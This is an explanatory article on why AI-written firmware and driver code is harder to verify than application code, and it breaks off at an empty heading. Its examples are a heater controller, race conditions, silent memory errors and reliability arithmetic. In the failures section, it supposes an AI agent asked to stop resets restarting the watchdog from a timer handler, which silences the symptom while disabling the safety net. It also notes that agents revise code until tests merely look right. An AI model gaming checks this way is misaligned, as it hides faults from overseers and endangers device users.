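# Safety and reliability of AI-written firmware and driver code compared with application code

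## What firmware and driver code is, and how AI is used to write it

Firmware is software stored on a device that directly controls the device's hardware. Washing machines, brake controllers, thermostats and insulin pumps all contain it. Much of it runs on microcontrollers, small chips that each hold a processor, memory and hardware interfaces. In a larger computer, a device driver operates one piece of hardware, such as a network card, for other software. Drivers often run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

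Both kinds of code work through peripherals, the hardware units that a processor controls, such as timers, bus interfaces and sensors. Each peripheral has registers, hardware locations whose bits configure it or report its state. On most microcontrollers, registers have addresses as memory cells do, so a program can start a motor by storing a number at an address. A peripheral can also raise an interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor suspend the running code and immediately run a short function called a handler. With direct memory access (DMA), hardware moves data to or from memory without the processor, so the contents of a buffer can change even when the program is not writing to it.

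Devices built this way are embedded systems. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, describe them as units that combine software and hardware to do a dedicated job under strict resource, timing and safety constraints. They also list the standards that guide development where a failure could hurt someone: IEC 61508 for general machinery, ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft. Such standards use integrity levels (the names vary) to set how rigorously a team must develop and check its software.

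### Four kinds of code

A web or desktop application gets the most help from its operating system. Each running program, or process, has its own memory, so a stray write damages only that process. A kernel driver also runs within a full operating system, but it shares the kernel's memory, so a stray write can corrupt unrelated data or halt the machine.

Some firmware runs on a real-time operating system (RTOS), such as FreeRTOS or Zephyr, which is a small scheduler and library built to run tasks by fixed deadlines. Bare-metal firmware runs without an operating system. On both, the usual last resort after a crash is the watchdog, a timer that resets the device unless the software regularly restarts the countdown.

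| | Web or desktop application | Kernel driver | RTOS firmware | Bare-metal firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory | Yes, for each process | No, shares the kernel's | Usually no; partial protection on some chips | No |
| Crash report | Log or memory dump, with little effort | Kernel log or dump, if the machine can still write one | Only what the team configures | Only what the team writes |
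| Restart | Automatic, for that process alone | Often a reboot of the whole machine | Watchdog resets the chip | Watchdog resets the chip, if the team turned it on |
| Drivers | Ready to use | The kernel has bus and memory services; the driver is the missing part | Many in Zephyr; FreeRTOS largely leaves them to chip vendors | A vendor's library, or the team's own code |
| Updates | A download, often within minutes | Usually with a system update | The team must build in an update mechanism, or use a cable | As for RTOS firmware |

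The order of the middle two columns is debatable, because a driver can call on more services than RTOS firmware can, but a driver crash can take down more software. RTOSes also differ from one another. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that moving a program from one RTOS to another typically means changing how it manages tasks, synchronises them, keeps time and handles memory, even when its purpose stays the same.

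### A heater controller

One small device can serve as an example from here on. A microcontroller switches a heater through one of its pins, which drives a transistor that carries the heater's current. A temperature sensor sits on a two-wire bus called I2C. A stop button raises an interrupt, and the handler switches the heater off. There is a watchdog, and an RTOS runs three tasks:

- Every 5 ms, the over-temperature cut-off check compares the latest reading with a fixed limit and switches the heater off above it.
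- Every 10 ms, heater control decides whether the heater should be on or off to hold the target temperature.
- Every 50 ms, telemetry sends readings out over a serial link, with DMA moving the bytes.

Because these periods are short, engineers want to know each task's worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long its code can take on given hardware. If the cut-off check could ever take 6 ms, it could not run every 5 ms.

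Most embedded infrastructure runs on C code, according to *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis. The code below sets up the heater pin and switches it. Its addresses are those of the nRF52840, a 32-bit microcontroller from Nordic Semiconductor.

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#define OUTSET (*(volatile uint32_t *)0x50000508u)
#define OUTCLR (*(volatile uint32_t *)0x5000050Cu)
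#define DIRSET (*(volatile uint32_t *)0x50000518u)
#define HEATER (1u << 13)

void heater_init(void) {
    OUTCLR = HEATER;
    DIRSET = HEATER;
}
void heater_on(void)  { OUTSET = HEATER; }
void heater_off(void) { OUTCLR = HEATER; }
```

The `#include` line brings in number types of exact size, such as `uint32_t`, an unsigned 32-bit number that matches the width of the chip's registers.

The next three lines name three registers. `0x50000508u` is a hexadecimal address. The part in brackets before it makes the compiler treat that number as the address of a 32-bit location, and the leading asterisk lets the code read or write that location. The word `volatile` makes the compiler carry out every access as written. Without it, the compiler could drop a write because nothing in the program reads the value back, and the heater would never switch.

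`HEATER` is 1 shifted left by 13 places, which sets only the bit for pin 13. Shifting this 32-bit number by 32 or more places would be undefined behaviour, meaning that the C language does not define the result and a compiler may do anything.

`heater_init` runs once at start-up. It first sets the pin's output value to low, meaning off, and then makes the pin an output, so the pin is already low when it begins to drive the transistor.

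`heater_on` and `heater_off` write the same bit to different registers. Writing a 1 to `OUTSET` drives the corresponding pin high, writing a 1 to `OUTCLR` drives it low, and writing a 0 to either register leaves the pin unchanged. The code therefore doesn't need to read the state of the other pins first, so no interrupt can occur between a read and a write.

Working firmware would usually take these names from the vendor's header file or call an RTOS function instead. Somebody still has to get the addresses right, because nothing in C connects `0x5000050C` with switching off. If the first two addresses were swapped, the program would compile without a warning, but the stop button would turn the heater on.

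A watchdog reset adds a short delay before any of this code runs. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the nRF52840 takes 0.3 to 2.3 ms from power-on to the first application function, depending on the software framework. On the ESP32-S3, another common chip, built-in boot code and start-up routines lengthen this to 402 to 502 ms, about a hundred periods of the cut-off check.

### How a coding agent works

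A coding agent is an AI model that writes code, runs tools and revises its work based on their output. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program runs the commands in that text, such as "build this project", and adds the results to the model's next input.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the heater's temperature-reading code. The agent reads the task and the existing files, writes a first version and starts the build. The compiler reports a misspelt function name, and the agent corrects it. The agent then runs the program or its tests, finds a reading of 2,150 degrees where the test expected 21.5, corrects the scaling and runs everything again. It continues until it judges the work finished or reaches its time or spending limit.

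For example, the agent that Zhao and colleagues built for their experiments worked in an isolated container that held the task description, a table of which component connects to which pin, and the chip's normal build tools. It had to find and install any other libraries itself.

Application tests usually run on the machine where the agent works, so the agent can see within seconds what its program does. Because firmware is compiled for a different chip, the agent's machine cannot run it without extra equipment or software.

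One remedy is an emulator, a program that runs a device's compiled binary on an ordinary computer. Zhao and colleagues' EmbedGym combines existing emulators with simulated sensors, circuits and wireless links, and gives an agent three commands. `set` changes a physical quantity such as temperature, `do` triggers an event such as a button press, and `read` returns a pin level, the text on a display or other hardware state. For the heater, an agent could set the temperature above the limit, let a few milliseconds pass and read pin 13.

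The other remedy is a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which equipment drives the real board's inputs and measures its outputs. Either way, the test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is correct. For the cut-off check, the oracle might be a rule that pin 13 must be low within 10 ms of the simulated overheating. A compiler is a much weaker oracle because it checks only the form of the code, not the voltage on the pin.

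### How widely developers use AI for embedded code

AI tools are routine among developers in general. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 51% of professional developers reported using them daily, and 31% of all respondents used AI agents at work at least occasionally. The share using agents had risen to 59% by May 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Neither result is specific to embedded work, and figures for embedded developers alone are hard to find outside surveys by companies that sell tools. Interviews provide better evidence of how firms use AI, but they can't give a rate for the industry.

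For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, some of which don't make embedded products. They recorded the most advanced use of AI that each company had put into production. Seven companies used assistants to help with code, debugging and documentation, four used agents for bounded tasks such as code review or log analysis, and one used a workflow of several agents.

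One of the seven companies with assistants avoided using AI to generate embedded code because review and debugging remained difficult. Another, which had its own hardware and programming languages, used agents to review code and reported that fixing a bug now took hours instead of days or weeks. The interviewers recruited through professional networks, which favoured firms already interested in AI, so companies that use AI less are probably underrepresented.

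Sun and Staron's study is wholly about embedded work. They spoke to ten senior experts at four companies, in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. The experts described uses that go beyond autocomplete:

- Agents receive the compiler's output and correct their own errors, which one engineer said made the results much better.
- Models write unit tests and other test cases.
- Teams keep instruction files that tell the model about timing limits and hardware dependencies.

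Practice varied, though. The machinery company blocked outside AI tools, and an expert there said developers had to rewrite generated code rather than use it as it was. Sun and Staron chose people who were already working on AI adoption, so their study shows what is possible in such firms, not how common it is.

*Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 workshop with 40 staff of one embedded software company that employs about 20,000 people. Participants expected agents to take over much of the implementation within three to five years, while engineers check the results and supply knowledge of the product. 70% wanted developers in their teams to use agents rather than be replaced by them. One participant said that staff could currently use only tools on an approved list. The participants were managers, scrum masters,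 architects and product owners, so the workshop is better evidence of company plans than of how programmers work.

These three studies are also not fully independent of one another. All have authors at universities in Gothenburg, and at least two received funding from Software Center, a partnership between two of those universities and a group of companies. Some of the same firms may well appear in more than one study.

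AI use in operating-system code can be partly counted because Linux asks contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, a participant in a Linux kernel mailing list thread on attribution reported 706 tagged changes in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5% of the total. The participant also complained that contributors widely ignore the rule, so 5% is a minimum. The figure covers the whole kernel, including drivers.

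## Why firmware is harder to verify than application code

A passing test shows that a program behaved correctly once, under the test's conditions and in the ways the test checked. For most application code, that is fairly good evidence that the code works. Several features of firmware and drivers weaken this evidence, though some also affect application code, and firmware has a few advantages of its own.

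### The result is a physical state

Most application code produces data, such as a web page or a database row, and a test can read all of it. The heater controller drives current through a heater, and the messages it prints are only indirect evidence of that current.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the firmware had to switch an optical sensor between ultraviolet and ambient-light modes every second and print both readings. The agent wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The code compiled, ran and printed an ultraviolet reading of 0 beside an ambient reading of 45,000. A working sensor also reads 0 for ultraviolet indoors, so the log looked right. The agent found the mistake only when it could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and saw that the reading was still 0.

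Applications have a similar problem when their effects occur in another system, for example when a mail service accepts a message and never delivers it. Testers can usually replace the mail service with a software stand-in, but a stand-in for a sensor is harder to build because it has to imitate a physical part. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing emulators for limited peripheral fidelity and incomplete timing models. EmbedGym has since narrowed this gap.

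### The specification is in several places

The right value for one register may depend on the datasheets for the chip and the sensor, the chip's errata (the manufacturer's list of known faults), and the circuit diagram. For example, if a heater's transistor circuit inverts the signal, driving the control pin high switches the heater off, and the chip's documentation can't show this.

Zhao and colleagues found that datasheets often leave start-up sequences or default register values ambiguous, and that modules from different vendors vary in their pins and bus addresses. For 16 peripherals, an agent compared the datasheets with drivers that already worked on real hardware and drew up 1,085 checklist rows. A human expert still had to settle 61 design decisions, about four per peripheral.

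Even a clear datasheet may not describe the part on the board. According to its datasheet, the HMC5883L compass chip releases a new measurement only after a program has read all three axes. One AI-written program read only two, so in emulation the heading froze at its first value, as the datasheet implies it should. The real board carried a compatible clone without this requirement, so the faulty program appeared to work there. A hardware test can therefore pass faulty code because of the particular unit tested.

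Some faults are outside the code. In Li and colleagues' tests, one task failed because a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt microcontroller unstable. Another failed because rotary knob models differ in which direction counts as clockwise.

Application developers who depend on other companies' web services also work from incomplete documentation, and those services can change without notice. Firmware's target stays fixed once a team has settled the circuit board and its parts, whereas a web application has to work on many browsers and phones. Drivers for general-purpose computers don't have this advantage.

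### Inputs arrive at any moment

An interrupt can occur between almost any two machine instructions. A test usually controls an input's value but not exactly when it arrives, and the number of possible instants is huge. *Effective verification of low-level software with nested interrupts* (Kroening, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an explosion in the number of cases, especially when one interrupt can suspend the handler of another.

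The typical fault is a race condition, which appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. *Automatic Detection, Validation and Repair of Race Conditions in Interrupt-Driven Embedded Software* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes one in an old serial-port driver for uCLinux, a version of Linux for small devices. Normally the interrupt handlers sent the data. If the driver flagged the port as faulty, it sent the data itself but left one handler enabled. An interrupt could then change the buffer position that the handler and driver shared, and the port would send the wrong data. A test would catch this only if it triggered the rarely used path for faulty ports and an interrupt arrived at the right instruction.

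Application code is in principle no easier to verify when the order of events can vary. Threads (parallel strands of one program) race with each other, and messages in a distributed system can arrive late, twice or out of order. A large distributed system probably has far more possible orderings of events than a heater controller.

Firmware is harder to verify mostly because the available tools suit application code better. Race detectors for applications can delay a thread to force an order of execution that exposes a race, but Wang and colleagues point out that software can't delay an interrupt handler like this. Many detectors also rely on threads being able to interrupt each other, whereas a handler can interrupt the main code but not the reverse. Some interrupts occur only when the hardware is in a particular state, and the detectors don't track that state.

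*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 concurrency bugs that developers had fixed between 2019 and 2023, 44% of them in drivers. Of the 200, 27.5% appeared only with specific interrupts, and 45% could not appear in the virtual machines of Syzbot, the leading continuous testing service for the kernel, because they needed hardware or settings that those machines lack. The second figure is more worrying for anyone who tests drivers without the device. However, 98.5% of the bugs needed no more than two threads, so testers rarely have to try large combinations of threads.

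### A race condition in numbers

Suppose the heater's sensor raises an interrupt 10 times a second, and the handler stores a temperature and the time of measurement. The main code reads the pair 10 times a second:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
volatile int32_t  temperature;  /* the handler writes both */
volatile uint32_t measured_at;

void read_pair(int32_t *t, uint32_t *when) {
    *t = temperature;
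    *when = measured_at;
}
```

If the interrupt occurs between the two reads, the main code gets the old temperature with the new time, so a stale reading looks fresh. `volatile` does not prevent this, because it does not block interrupts.

Let the unsafe window between the reads last 100 nanoseconds, about six clock cycles on the nRF52840. The main code spends 10 such windows, or one microsecond, of every second at risk. Each interrupt therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a window, and there are 10 interrupts a second:

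10 × 10 × 0.0000001 = 0.00001 per second

A fault that occurs at random, on average once every 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), has a 1 − e^(−0.00001*t*) chance of appearing at least once in *t* seconds of testing. A one-hour test has about a 3.5% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance takes about 83 hours. Across 10,000 devices in use, however, the fault occurs about every 10 seconds.

The calculation assumes that the interrupts and the reads are independent in time. If one clock drives both, their relative timing may hardly vary. The race might then never occur on the test board but occur often on a board whose code takes a few microseconds longer, and testing the first board for more hours would reveal little.

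A web service could contain the same mistake, but a load test can quickly send it millions of requests. The heater makes 36,000 reads an hour, and more computing power doesn't increase that rate. The usual repair is to disable the interrupt during the two reads. Wang and colleagues warn that disabling interrupts for too long can break timing requirements, so the repair also needs checking.

### Undefined behaviour changes with the build

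When C leaves an operation undefined, the result can depend on the optimisation setting, the processor, the compiler and the compiler's version, according to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018). For example, `1u << n` is undefined when `n` is 32. On an ordinary PC, the processor's shift instruction ignores all but the lowest five bits of the count, so the result is typically 1. The corresponding instruction on an Arm microcontroller gives 0. An optimising compiler may produce something else. The same source code can therefore behave differently in a unit test on the developer's PC than on the device.

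Compilers also use undefined behaviour to optimise code, which can surprise developers, according to *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026). Many teams debug with optimisation off and ship with it on, so if they test only the debug build, the build they ship is untested.

That study concerns desktop Linux, so C and C++ applications have this problem too. But many applications use languages such as Python or Java, which leave much less behavior undefined. C applications can also run with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler inserts to catch errors while the program runs. MemorySanitizer, for example, adds about 150% to run time, which is acceptable on a PC but often too slow for a microcontroller with a 5 ms deadline.

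Sometimes the compiler introduces the error. *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It* (Eide and Regehr, 2008) reports that all thirteen production-quality C compilers tested generated incorrect code for some accesses to `volatile` variables. The result is too old to be strong evidence about today's compilers, but it is a reason to test the binary as well as read the source.

### Memory errors can be silent

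On a desktop, the operating system usually stops a program that writes where it shouldn't. Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018), in *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, measured how much of this protection survives on smaller devices. They planted five kinds of memory error in each of two widely used libraries, then triggered the same ten errors on four systems:

| System | Crash or reboot | Late crash | Hang | Wrong results | No visible effect |
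|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board with desktop Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router with embedded Linux | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IP camera with uClinux | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bare-metal board | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

None of the ten errors crashed the bare-metal board, and after half of them it kept running with no visible sign of a fault. A test that only checks for crashes would have missed all ten. The corrupted data could still cause problems later, far from the faulty line.

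The experimenters left the chip's optional memory protection unit off because that is common practice. Turning it on should catch some of these errors, but the device also needs a way to report them. *Side-Channel Aware Fuzzing* (2019) notes that a device without an operating system has trouble communicating faults to the outside, even when its processor has memory-management hardware. The general finding still holds. *SysFuSS* (2026) lists memory violations that don't cause an immediate crash as a reason firmware needs special monitoring.

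Firmware can avoid part of this problem by design. Many small firmware programs reserve all their memory at build time and never allocate any while running, which rules out two of the five planted errors, overflowing an allocated block and freeing a block twice. Few desktop applications could work this way.

### Observation changes the timing

An engineer who suspects a fault will often add a print statement. Over a serial link at 115,200 bits per second, a 20-character line takes about 1.7 ms to send. If the program waits for the line to finish sending, that takes about a third of the 5 ms between the heater's cut-off checks.

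Putting that print statement between the two reads in the race above would widen the unsafe window from 100 nanoseconds to 1.7 milliseconds, and the fault would appear about every six seconds. Once the engineer deleted the line, the fault would return to once in 28 hours and seem to be fixed. A print statement elsewhere could instead hide a fault.

Debuggers can also disturb firmware, because stopping the processor does not stop the hardware around it. A heater stays on if its pin was high, sensors keep sending data, and the watchdog may reset the chip. Print statements and debuggers disturb threaded applications too, but a delay of a few milliseconds seldom makes an ordinary application behave incorrectly.

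Some processors can record their own execution in hardware with little disturbance. Muench and colleagues found this hard to rely on, because makers of cheap chips often leave the recording circuit out to save space. On other devices, the makers had disabled it for security, used its pins for something else or never connected them. An emulator doesn't need this circuit because it can pause the whole simulated machine, including its clock, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the hardware.

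### Devices in the field are hard to observe and update

A home heater may have no network connection, so its manufacturer may not learn of a fault until a customer returns the unit. By then, the memory that held the evidence has lost power. *Ember-IO* (2023) describes microcontroller devices as known for limited security testing and patch management.

Some engineers can't observe a device's internal workings, even on the bench, because they are integrating another company's closed product. The Waterloo thesis *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* proposes measuring power consumption to tell whether an input has triggered a new response. The method worked consistently when the response involved at least five instructions that used memory.

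These conditions make testing before release more important for firmware. A web team can accept some faults and fix them as reports arrive, but a firmware team may not receive those reports or have an easy way to fix the faults.

### How much testing would be enough

The example gave the rate of the race condition. In practice, a team knows only how many hours the code has run without failure, and wants to conclude that the failure rate is low. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*). To support a rate below *r* at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so *T* must be at least about 3/*r* hours.

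| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one device | On 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

The last row reflects a real requirement. For functions that operate continuously, the highest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires, on average, less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

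Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Software that just met this target would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure.

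They also considered ways around this. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. For one program they studied, the extrapolation itself required finding a bug that would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Developers can also run three separately written versions of a program and use the majority result. Suppose the program runs once a second and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Versions written by the same AI model would come from the same training, so independence would be even harder to justify.

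The limit is less severe for some systems that rarely receive input. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could reach Butler and Finelli's target in about 1.3 years. The heater's cut-off check runs 200 times a second, so testing it this way would save no time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that evidence can justify as "relatively modest". These positions are compatible because a few months of testing can support a modest claim about a heater, but no realistic amount can support the strictest claims about an aircraft. Those claims need another kind of evidence, such as formal proof.

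The same arithmetic applies to application code, but a program such as a photo editor is not expected to fail less than once in 100 million hours. The formula also assumes that test inputs resemble those in real use, that the test detects every failure and that the software does not change. However, tests can miss silent memory errors, and every revision, strictly speaking, resets the count of failure-free hours to zero.

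### What AI authorship makes worse

Nearly all of these obstacles would exist even if people wrote every line. Interrupts are just as unpredictable for human-written code, and testing has the same limits. AI authorship makes some of these obstacles worse, mainly where the author's knowledge or the reviewer's time is already limited.

Models learn from public code, and for many chips there is little of it. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent given five attempts solved all 42 tasks with the popular Arduino framework but only 28 of 42 with Zephyr, probably, they think, because training data contains little Zephyr material. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar gap with newer models and attributed it to Zephyr's more explicit configuration and more complicated interfaces. Both explanations may be partly right, but missing knowledge clearly matters, because short notes by human experts raised the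 number of Zephyr tasks solved to 41. Notes that a model wrote from its own memory did not help overall and sometimes reinforced wrong assumptions about the platform.

Similar platforms are also easy to confuse. When Huang and colleagues had models translate programs between embedded operating systems, some results looked reasonable but misinterpreted a parameter or left out an unstated rule of the target system. The average pass rate for the hardest translation, from Harmony to RT-Thread, was about 17%. People make such mistakes too, but engineers working with a new chip usually know they are unfamiliar with it and look things up. A reviewer reading fluent AI-written code can't tell from its style that the model was unfamiliar with the platform.

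Weak tests are also a bigger problem when an agent writes the code, because the agent revises it until the visible results look right, which fixes only the faults the tests can detect. Better access to the hardware helps, but the agent must also interpret the output correctly. In 43% of the runs that still failed with full access to EmbedGym, the agent overlooked a bug visible in its own simulator output.

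The volume of code also makes verification harder, because a coding agent can write changes much faster than anyone can read them closely enough to find kernel concurrency bugs. Gong and colleagues report that confirming a single such bug often took several hours of careful reasoning about the code. Among the 85 bugs whose discovery they could trace, people had found 66% without automated tools, so close human reading is still one of the main defences against these faults.

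## Failures that AI-written firmware and drivers can cause

A defect in firmware can leave a heater on, and a defect in a kernel driver can stop a whole computer. Human programmers also make all the mistakes below. The C fragments illustrate these mistakes in code for the heater controller. They are not model output, and a compiler would accept all of them.

### Wrong bit or scaling formula

If a device's heater is on pin 13 but the code defines `HEATER` as `1u << 12`, every function writes to the correct registers but controls pin 12 instead. If pin 12 drives a buzzer, the buzzer sounds when the device should be heating, and someone will probably notice.

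A scaling error is harder to spot. The heater's sensor might report temperature in steps of 1/128 °C, as Texas Instruments' TMP117 does. Other sensors use other steps, and a model can apply the wrong part's formula:

```c
int32_t celsius(int16_t raw) {
    return raw / 256;   /* this sensor needs raw / 128 */
}
```

This function returns half the true temperature. With a target of 40 °C, the heater control keeps heating until the reading is 40 °C, when the real temperature is 80 °C. The cut-off check has a limit of 60 °C but never triggers, because it uses the same wrong reading. Telemetry shows a steady 40 °C. In a room at 20 °C the device would report 10 °C, which a person at the bench might question, but an agent that sees only the log can't compare the reading with the room.

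### Inverted pin polarity

On a board whose transistor circuit inverts the signal, the functions from the earlier example do the opposite of what their names suggest:

```c
void heater_on(void)  { OUTSET = HEATER; }  /* high: heater off */
void heater_off(void) { OUTCLR = HEATER; }  /* low: heater on */
```

A device with this code never warms up from cold, so the first test on a real board reveals the mistake. A partial repair is more dangerous. An agent that learns only that the heater stays cold might swap the two calls inside heater control and change nothing else. Heating would then work normally, but the stop button and the cut-off check would still call `heater_off`, which turns the heater on.

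Above 60 °C, the cut-off check would keep switching the heater on and heater control would keep switching it off. The check runs twice as often as heater control, so the heater would be on at least half the time. A test that never exceeds 60 °C would miss this fault. The safe repair is to swap the registers inside the two functions and set the pin high at start-up, so that every caller gets the right result.

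### Outputs left undefined at start-up

The software does not control pin 13 until `heater_init` runs. The nRF52840's pins start as disconnected inputs, so the transistor's control terminal floats unless a resistor on the board holds it at the "off" level. Code cannot make up for a missing resistor because it is not running yet. On the ESP32-S3, as described earlier, the delay before software controls a pin can last half a second.

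Code can also create a gap of its own. On the inverting board, this start-up function does things in the wrong order:

```c
void board_init(void) {
    DIRSET = HEATER;   /* the pin now drives low: heater on */
    sensor_init();     /* takes 50 ms */
    OUTSET = HEATER;   /* high: heater off */
}
```

A 50 ms pulse barely warms a heater, but it could open a valve or jerk a motor. If the sensor has failed and `sensor_init` never returns, the heater stays on.

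*GenAI for Firmware*, an article by Promwad, a company that sells firmware development, lists enabling a peripheral before its clock as a mistake in generated code. On many chips, settings written before the clock starts are lost without an error.

### A missing `volatile`

In the original design, the stop button's handler switches the heater off directly. Suppose it sets a flag instead:

```c
static int stop_pressed;   /* should be volatile */

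void stop_handler(void) { stop_pressed = 1; }

void heat_until_stopped(void) {
    heater_on();
    while (!stop_pressed) { }
    heater_off();
}
```

Nothing inside the loop changes `stop_pressed`, so an optimising compiler can produce code that reads it only once, before the loop begins. If the value was 0, the processor loops forever without reading it again. Pressing the button changes the flag in memory, but the heater stays on. With optimisation off, the compiled code normally reads the flag on every pass, so the button works in the debug build but fails in the release build.

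### DMA and a stale cache

`volatile` affects only the compiler. Many faster processors have a data cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. DMA typically writes to main memory without updating the cache, so the processor may keep reading an old copy.

The nRF52840 has no data cache. Suppose the team moves the heater to a chip with an Arm Cortex-M7 processor, which usually has one, and uses DMA to fetch sensor readings. The code then needs the third line here:

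```c
start_sensor_dma(buffer, sizeof buffer);
wait_for_dma();
SCB_InvalidateDCache_by_Addr(buffer, sizeof buffer);
latest = decode(buffer);
```

That line discards the cached copy, so the next read comes from main memory. Without it, `latest` could stay at 35 °C while the heater passes 60 °C, and the cut-off check would not trigger. The fault would be intermittent, because the reading would update whenever the processor happened to reuse that part of the cache. The buffer must also fill whole cache lines, typically 32 bytes each, or discarding the copy could corrupt a neighbouring variable.

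Outgoing data needs the opposite step. Before DMA sends telemetry, the code has to write the cached data back to memory, or it will send old readings.

Promwad describes a generated sensor driver that ran without errors on a Cortex-M4 evaluation board, then corrupted a small share of transfers on a Cortex-M7. The article explains the mechanism well, but it names no product or customer, so it is weak evidence that the event happened.

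### A stop request lost to an interrupt

The race described earlier mixed an old temperature with a new timestamp. A race can also erase an interrupt's work. Here, bit 0 of `faults` records a sensor fault and bit 1 records that someone pressed stop:

```c
#define SENSOR  1u
#define STOPPED 2u
volatile uint32_t faults;

void stop_handler(void)       { faults |= STOPPED; }
void clear_sensor_fault(void) { faults &= ~SENSOR; }
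```

Clearing the sensor fault looks like one operation, but the processor reads `faults`, changes its own copy and writes the copy back. If someone presses stop between the read and the write, this happens:

| Step | Event | `faults` in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main code reads 1 (sensor fault) | 1 |
| 2 | The handler adds the stop bit | 3 |
| 3 | Main code clears the sensor bit in its old copy and writes the result | 0 |

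The stop request is lost, so the heater control code can switch the heater back on within 10 ms if it heats whenever `faults` is 0. As in the earlier race, `volatile` does not prevent this. The main code has to block the interrupt during the update or use an operation that the interrupt cannot split.

### An endless wait and a useless watchdog

Reading a sensor usually involves waiting for it to answer:

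```c
while (!(I2C_STATUS & READY)) { }
```

With a working sensor, the loop ends in well under a millisecond, but if a wire breaks and the ready bit never appears, it never ends. The heater pin keeps its last level, so a heater that was on stays on. The cut-off check may still run if its task has a higher priority, but it compares the limit with the last reading from before the break. If that reading was 38 °C, the check will use 38 °C every 5 ms while the heater gets hotter.

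The remedy is a time limit, after which the code switches the heater off and reports a fault. A developer can easily omit it because a bench test with a working sensor never needs it. Agents often miss such cases too. In 34.9% of the runs that still failed with full access to EmbedGym, Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had tested normal inputs but not the one that failed.

A watchdog should catch a program stuck in this loop, but the following handler defeats it:

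```c
void timer_handler(void) {   /* runs every 100 ms */
    watchdog_restart();
}
```

If firmware restarts the watchdog countdown from a timer interrupt handler, the chip never resets when the main code gets stuck, because the timer interrupts continue. An AI agent asked to stop unexpected resets might make this mistake because it does stop them. A sound design restarts the watchdog only after the important tasks have shown that they are still running.

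### Flash wear

Flash memory keeps its contents without power. Software has to erase a whole page before it can reuse any part of that page, and each erasure wears the page slightly. The nRF52840 has pages of 4,096 bytes, each rated for 10,000 erasures.

Suppose an agent adds a feature that saves the target temperature and total running time, 8 bytes altogether, once a second:

```c
void save_settings(const settings_t *s) {
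    flash_erase_page(SETTINGS_PAGE);
    flash_write(SETTINGS_PAGE, s, sizeof *s);
}
```

At one erasure a second, the page reaches its rated 10,000 erasures in about 2.8 hours. A one-hour test uses 36% of the page's rated life and passes. The rating is a guaranteed minimum, so most pages will last longer, but beyond it the page may stop holding data reliably. The heater could then start up with a corrupted target temperature.

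The usual solution is to add each new record after the last one and erase the page only when it is full. A page holds 512 records of 8 bytes, which multiplies its life by 512. Saving less often helps as well:

| Saves | Erasures | Time to 10,000 erasures |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | At every save | 2.8 hours |
| Every minute | At every save | 6.9 days |
| Every second | Every 512 saves | 59 days |
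| Every minute | Every 512 saves | 9.7 years |

In an application, saving settings every second is wasteful but usually harmless, because a computer's solid-state drive spreads writes across its flash. On a microcontroller, the firmware has to spread the writes itself.

Erasing before every save also puts the device's settings at risk. One erasure takes up to 85 ms on this chip, so the device could spend 8.5% of its time without a valid copy of its settings, and a power cut during that time would lose them.

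### An interrupted update

The same mistake is worse when the erased memory holds the program itself:

```c
flash_erase(APP_START, APP_SIZE);
while (receive_block(&block))
    flash_write(block.address, block.data, block.size);
```

A 256-kilobyte program takes about 23 seconds to arrive over a serial link at 115,200 bits per second. If power fails during that time, the device has neither the old program nor a complete new one. It can't start, and a watchdog reset only repeats the failure. Engineers call such a device "bricked". Unless a separate, intact start-up program can receive the update again, someone has to reload the chip by cable.

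A bench test with steady power would pass every time. But customers may unplug a device that shows nothing for 23 seconds because it looks broken. Safer designs keep the old program until the new one is complete and the device has checked it.

### Use-after-free in Linux LED drivers

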